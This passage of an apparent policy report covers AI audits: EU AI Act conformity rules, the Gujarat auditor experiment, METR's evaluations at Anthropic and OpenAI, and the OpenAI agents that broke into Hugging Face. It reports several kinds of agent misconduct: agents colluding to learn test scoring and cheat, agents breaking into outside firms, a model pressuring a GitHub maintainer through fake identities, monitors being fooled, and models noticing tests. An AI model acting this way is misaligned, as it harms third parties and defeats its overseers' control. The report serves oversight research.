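| The other seven areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The developer alone | December 2, 2027 |
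| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law for that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public authority replaces the private notified body.

AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law calls for a third-party assessment, but some of these laws let a manufacturer skip it by following harmonised standards in full. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI system, provided that it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. The same regulation took machinery out of the high-risk product category. The Commission must instead write equivalent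 AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

Europe's rules for software that screens job applicants are therefore the reverse of New York's. The tool must meet legal requirements, but the developer decides whether it does, not an independent auditor. A developer that deceives itself or others may face no outside check until a regulator investigates.

The preamble to the AI Act justifies limiting third-party assessment in the initial phase by noting that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety and that AI raises different kinds of risk. A certifier who knows how to test a pacemaker may have little idea how to judge a system that scores essays, and a certificate from an unqualified firm could be worse than none if people trusted it. National authorities can also demand documents, order a system off the market and impose fines. These powers matter only if the authorities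 use them, and New York's experience with complaints suggests that they won't hear about many of the problems unless they look for them.

The Act treats general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, separately, and the Commission enforces the duties on their developers.

### Late standards, later dates

The high-risk duties in the table were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the eight listed areas and a year later for products. The European Union postponed both dates in the July 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also banned "nudification" apps. According to the preamble, it did so because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise the system.

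In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to produce the necessary standards by April 2025. Legislators still described the standards as delayed when they passed the omnibus. The delay matters most for biometric systems. If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist when the duties begin, Article 43 will require every developer of such a system to use a notified body instead of internal assessment. Late standards would therefore increase demand for outside assessors when there may be few of them.

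Governments were also slow to set up the procedures for designating notified bodies. As a stopgap, the omnibus lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, if earlier checks covered the bodies' independence, competence and some other matters. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Applicants must use a new list of codes to state which kinds of AI they can assess. The codes distinguish, for instance, systems that process images from generative ones, which should make it harder for a firm to present experience with one technology as competence in another.

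Even under the later deadlines, a developer that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without any assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could in principle remain exempt for years. The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on August 2, 2030.

As of December 2026, the law does not yet require any high-risk system to pass these assessments, and nobody knows how well they work.

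### A certificate for the management system

In the meantime, companies can get a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 to show customers. Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, published this standard in December 2023 for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

The standard describes a management system. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to deal with those risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certification firm checks whether the organisation has these processes and follows them. It then returns for regular surveillance audits.

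None of this sets a limit on how often a model may give a wrong answer or how unequally it may treat two groups. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model rejects reliable borrowers from one district far more often than those from other districts. The bank could follow its approved testing procedure, record the disparity, and have the responsible manager accept the risk. An auditor could find every document in order, and the certificate would be correct even though the model still rejected those borrowers more often.

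A company may release several new versions of a model between audits, and the auditor may look at the process for approving releases without testing any of the new versions.

PIP had this problem in a simpler form. TÜV's approval of its quality system remained in place throughout the fraud, and TÜV's lawyers defended the audits partly by citing the ISO standards that notified bodies followed. Silicone gel has a known composition, so one laboratory test of an implant could have shown that the paperwork was false. For many AI systems, specialists do not yet agree on which test would show whether the paperwork is accurate.

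A management-system certificate still makes it more likely that a named person is responsible for a risk, that the company keeps records of incidents, and that an investigator can later reconstruct who knew what. But it does not show that an AI system complies with the AI Act, which has its own requirements for a developer's quality system. European standards committees have been drafting a separate standard for those requirements.

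### Who chooses and pays the auditor

PIP chose TÜV and paid its fees. No court found that this made the auditors lenient, and the case cannot show how common such leniency is. Much better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant could choose its auditor and negotiate the fee. Over two years, the researchers and the regulator tested a different system on about half of 473 plants and kept the existing system for the rest. In the reformed group, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated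 the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Plants in that group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, compared with plants under the old system.

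The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the reason to please a client, while repeat measurements make lying risky. The regulator could also shut down a plant, and honest reports would probably have had less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

The AI Act mostly keeps the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under Article 43, a developer that needs a notified body may choose any of them. The 2026 omnibus makes an exception for systems that the Commission supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model or those that form part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly. The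 developer still pays the notified body directly. The exception stops these developers from picking a lenient assessor, but it falls well short of what Gujarat tried. It also covers few systems, because most high-risk AI needs no outside assessment.

Some of the Gujarat reforms would transfer to AI easily. Regulators could assign assessors and pay them from a common fund that developers contribute to. Repeat measurements are feasible wherever a test has a fixed procedure. Two laboratories that run the same face recognition system on the same photographs should count nearly the same number of false matches, and a large gap would show that one of them had made a mistake or lied. Auditors who calculate New York's impact ratios from the same applicant records should also get nearly the same results.

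Other parts would be harder to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit on chimney emissions and an accepted instrument for measuring them. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a general-purpose chatbot is safe enough for a school, and the regulator may not learn from a repeat test which of them to believe. Random assignment also needs a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors. Such a pool could develop for ordinary biometric or medical software, but the few people able to evaluate the most advanced models may already have ties to the developers.

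Independent payment would not have fixed everything that went wrong at PIP either. The Gujarat auditors mostly knew the truth and had reasons to hide it, whereas TÜV's auditors never discovered it, as far as the courts established. An independently paid auditor might have read the purchasing records just as carelessly. Repeat checks would have helped more, because a second team that arrived unannounced and tested a few implants would have found the wrong gel.

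## Outside evaluation of frontier AI developers

Gujarat's auditors became more truthful after researchers changed, among other things, who chose and paid them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the best-known outside evaluator of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

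METR still needs a developer's permission to enter its offices or read its records, because it has no legal right to do either. A company that dislikes METR's findings can refuse to invite it back. In 2026 several leading developers gave METR access, and the results are the best available evidence of what outside evaluators can learn about developers.

### Could AI agents go rogue inside the company?

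METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by using software tools, and all four companies use them for their own engineering work. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR split the question into means, motive and opportunity, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

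The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents.

To judge the agents' means, METR ran six benchmarks and set eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some projects of this kind that would take a human expert weeks. They did best when progress was easy to check, and were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

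To assess motive, METR collected incidents from published documents, private reports from the companies and its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user allowed and how much it had done to hide this. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

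The evidence on opportunity included a three-week exercise in which a METR researcher inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had had access to the researcher's notes. Models in early 2026 needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors could read that reasoning, so METR thought a model would find it very hard to do what the researcher had done.

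METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that in early 2026, agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, but it does so in a document that also thanks its donors, which is a reason to treat the claim with some caution. The assessment's design fixes one clear weakness of earlier evaluations. Most of them examined a single model just before its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for some time. METR assessed the company instead, and METR or others can repeat the assessment at intervals.

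The companies kept some control over what the public learned. METR wrote a private report for each of them, and each could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published version.

### Why it is hard to show that an ability is missing

An agent that breaks into a test server has shown that it can break into that server. An agent that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. Another team may get the same model to succeed a month later.

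If testers try a model in 300 situations and it behaves well in all of them, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the model misbehaves with probability p each time, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean results, a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean results.

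Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. They never quite are, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company's own assessment, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, repeating the test makes the result more precise without making it more accurate.

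Evaluators therefore look for other evidence. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR relied partly on how the models were built, which limited how much they could reason without writing it down. It also gave weight to "noteworthy absences of evidence", meaning the lack of signs that people would probably have seen by then if the danger were real.

A review from the same month relied partly on such an absence. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because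 its own later tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

That last argument works for a model the public can use, since many people would have had the chance to notice, but it is much weaker for a model that only the developer's staff have tried.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In the autumn METR investigated whether progress inside Anthropic was speeding up and whether AI was the cause. It could not have determined this by testing released models. If each model helps to build the next, everyone else could have less and less time to respond.

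The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this evaluation at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

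Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

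When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and only Anthropic had access to them.

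METR was less sure about the cause, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled and the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's extra help. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Setting up an experiment 12 times faster doesn't shorten the training run that follows, so research as a whole can speed up by much less.

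The estimate applies to tasks that software can grade. METR did not know how far the gains extended to messier work. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon be able to do so.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

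The public therefore has an estimate of about twofold acceleration, and benchmark evidence compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly threefold. Part of what persuaded METR to settle near two is not public. Readers at least know that something is missing, whereas patients whose implants carried a TÜV certificate did not.

Bot Mutiny, citing METR's account of the process, reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that applies even to an evaluator that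 takes no money.

METR's most pointed finding came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

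The factor of 1.97 was just below 2, but a reader of the public version would have assumed a comfortable gap. Chan and Huamani report that METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this comparison without the private version.

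### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information confidential. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company responds by showing evaluators what it can't show everyone and letting them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

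The point about other developers is stronger than trade secrecy claims usually are, because anyone who fears that AI is advancing too fast has reason to oppose publishing a guide to speeding it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and the company made them while preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether it removed a given paragraph out of concern about the pace of AI or to protect its commercial interests.

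METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". One of METR's researchers had already made a broader case for openness in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

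Cotra expects openness to have several benefits. Companies could more easily copy each other's safety work, which they mostly learn about from public documents that rarely give enough detail. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from a faster race, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra accepts that openness has limits. When METR investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

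This case is strongest for safety techniques, such as ways of training a model to behave or monitoring what it does, because the aim is for others to copy them. It is weaker for the evidence on acceleration, since evidence that research has sped up may also show how to speed it up. Confidential disclosure to a public authority would avoid this problem. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if they were necessary to get the assessment, but supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

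### From a ten-day test to continuous checks

Outside evaluations can differ greatly in how much testing the evaluator does itself. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September 2026 (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

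In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The November assessment drew on eleven weeks of data and interviews. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided which non-public facts METR could publish.

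Anthropic announced broader access for METR on October 15. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. Giving up the veto was a real concession, but it didn't prevent redaction, as METR's readers found three weeks later.

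*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, offers a scale for comparing such arrangements. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers but does not carry them out. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, auditors examine one system for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels require more time, deeper access and more checking of the company's claims about both itself and its models. At Level 4, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

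Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice of the time at about Level 1 and proposed Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The Mythos 5.1 evaluation fits the description of Level 1. METR's autumn work at Anthropic went further, because it covered the organisation and lasted for months, but METR still depended on records that Anthropic supplied voluntarily.

Level 4 goes far beyond that. An auditor guarding against deception can't assume that the model on the test server is the one the company uses, or that the training records are complete. TÜV made a similar assumption about PIP's paperwork. The auditor would need an independent way to confirm what the developer's computers were training and running, without exposing the model or customers' data to theft. Engineers have proposed methods for this, but have not yet shown that the methods work across an uncooperative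 company's data centres.

### Who can stop a release

Governments also have their own evaluators. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests whether models can help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, how well models act without supervision, and how easily users can defeat their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the national standards agency, NIST, and concentrates on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. Both can draw on government specialists and secret information about weapons that a nonprofit would struggle to obtain.

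Although both institutes are official bodies, their work overlaps with METR's. Like METR, they began by relying on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. The institutes need no agreement to test models that anyone can download, and in 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way.

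Government testing can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person, the maintainer of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, to approve malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Evaluators learn more from realistic tests than from artificial ones, but realistic tests need firmer barriers.

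Neither government gave its institute the power to block a release. If the evaluators find something alarming, they can tell the developer and their own ministers, but someone else has to act. The European Commission has more power. Under the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. METR gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office and works with the British institute, so some of its expertise reaches officials who have legal powers to act.

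In other cases, METR depends on the developer to act on its findings, and developers sometimes do. After METR criticised the February Risk Report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the repairs.

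## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In May 2026 METR judged that AI agents at the leading developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Two months later OpenAI ran an internal test of its agents' hacking ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of those then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took private code and data and gained administrator-level access to some of its systems.

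No outside evaluator was watching the test, and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for what went wrong. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the break-in.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

The most detailed account of who knew what comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which the company published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
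|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool flags odd activity in the research network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Agents turn out to control a shared server | OpenAI's incident responders, who take the server offline |
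| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | The public, but nobody yet names OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection | OpenAI, which informs Hugging Face |
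| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the agents' behaviour for weeks. OpenAI's later report shows that some of them had noticed parts of it. The on-call staff who handled the June alert saw that agents were using a shared server to pass messages, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, responders found that agents had taken over that server. They repaired what they could and reported the flaw to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

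An outside evaluator who interviewed those leaders in early July would probably have heard about a software flaw but not about agents working together. To learn about the agents, the evaluator would have needed to see the alerts or talk to the people who answered them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI went public the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference, where its researchers disclosed that agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

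One commentator, in *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, called it fortunate that the agents had hacked Hugging Face, because nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have learned of its internal failures. OpenAI might well have discovered those failures anyway, since the alert of July 19 concerned its own systems. It is more doubtful that OpenAI would have told the public. It announced nothing after the events of May, June or early July, and Platformer points out that American law did not require it to publish nearly this much detail. Hugging Face, by contrast, had customers to warn and no reason to protect OpenAI.

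OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, and it found three incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. One of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Including Hugging Face, AI agents under test had broken into four organisations, and Anthropic discovered three of those break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement.

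### Six days at OpenAI

On July 28 METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, developers would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth to establish what motivated the agents and how training and working conditions produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them.

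The next day METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would carry out an investigation covering the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own report, which METR had not seen in advance and whose claims it did not check.

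OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. This excluded the signals in May and the agents' deeper break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which came after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test's design had encouraged the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, whether its planned repairs would be enough, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. They also did not cover the June 27 decision to let the test continue, although it fell within the investigation period, so nobody independent has examined that decision.

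METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. The evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions at some length. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had blocked access to that model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

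For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its drafts that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back and provided about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test whether it now had nearly everything, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It estimated from this that it held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. TÜV never made a comparable check at PIP.

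From the extra data, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could cheat on tasks they had found impossible. Early news reports, including The Decoder's, had explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, while about 30 were mostly after solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check those figures carefully. If they are roughly right, a developer that only hid the answers better would not remove the more common motive.

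METR also searched all its transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them went through with it, although many agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

METR's team of three could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. It gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and they tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When METR asked another copy for a second opinion, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR had no evidence that the copies were lying, but said it might not have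 been able to tell.

A model from another developer would at least have had different biases. Readers asked METR whether its terms ruled out using one, and the published report does not make this clear.

### What a future invitation is worth

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR stated that, apart from what the report marks as missing, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. By that measure, OpenAI interfered less than Anthropic did in November.

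OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says in a footnote that it depends on good relations with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting ...", but it stands by its substantive claims.

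Few auditors admit as much as METR does in this footnote. The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one respect, because readers now know which way its emphasis is probably skewed, if it is skewed. But they still can't tell which sentences METR would have written differently without this pressure. Although METR refuses to take developers' money, it still faces the pressure because only developers can invite it back.

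Critics on the forum LessWrong made the same point more bluntly. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, decides what to examine, can compel companies to hand over evidence, and publishes its conclusions without the airline's approval. Another reader objected that the team was too small, the questions were too narrow, and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol would be unacceptable if models ever really did conspire. Both readers mostly criticized OpenAI's terms, and the first praised the investigators' work.

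Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, drew the same comparison. According to Common Dreams, they accepted that the break-in was less severe than a plane crash but called it serious, costly and unlikely to be the last. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement, but Arnold and Llerena argued that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. Lieu's office observes that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. But the police are a poor substitute for a federal body of this kind, because computer crime laws generally require intent to break in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had that intent.

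METR defends its investigation partly on practical grounds. Its team began work nine days after OpenAI discovered the connection, while the company's own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts, answered questions freely and invited the team back twice to fill gaps METR had pointed out. METR calls this "an excellent precedent". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR said from the start that its review would be brief and would not look for root causes. One LessWrong reader who thought the report too limited still found it much better than having only OpenAI's version.

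Security is also a reason to limit what outside investigators can do. The unreleased model's transcripts could reveal how OpenAI trained it, and hackers target evaluators too. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its public systems earlier in the year, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a good reason to make investigators work on the developer's premises, but a much weaker reason to rule out questions about the developer's own conduct.

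The air-accident comparison is strongest on access. An investigator with a legal right of entry doesn't need an invitation and can't lose access by writing a harsh report, so the worry in METR's footnote would not arise. But engineers who fear a lawsuit may say less to such an investigator than OpenAI's nine researchers did. Aviation law partly addresses this by barring the NTSB's own reports from evidence in suits for damages. The NTSB also relies on technical staff from manufacturers and airlines, much as METR relied on OpenAI's, and like METR it cannot fine anyone or order a repair.

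In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, how training produced this behaviour is the question most worth answering, and METR left it out.

### What European law asks of the most capable models

Besides telling the public, OpenAI informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

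The AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. A model presumptively belongs there if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Article 55 gives the developers of such models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use
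- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The July incident involves all of these duties. OpenAI was carrying out the kind of evaluation the first duty requires when it arguably fell short on the second and fourth.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. Part of the reason is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that forces a company to rebuild servers might count as serious harm to property. But if agents escape, move around the developer's own network for a month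 and damage nothing outside it, that probably isn't a serious incident under this definition. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI in May and June, when a report would have been most useful.

A voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills some of the gap. It also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and to send a first report within five days of learning of the model's role.

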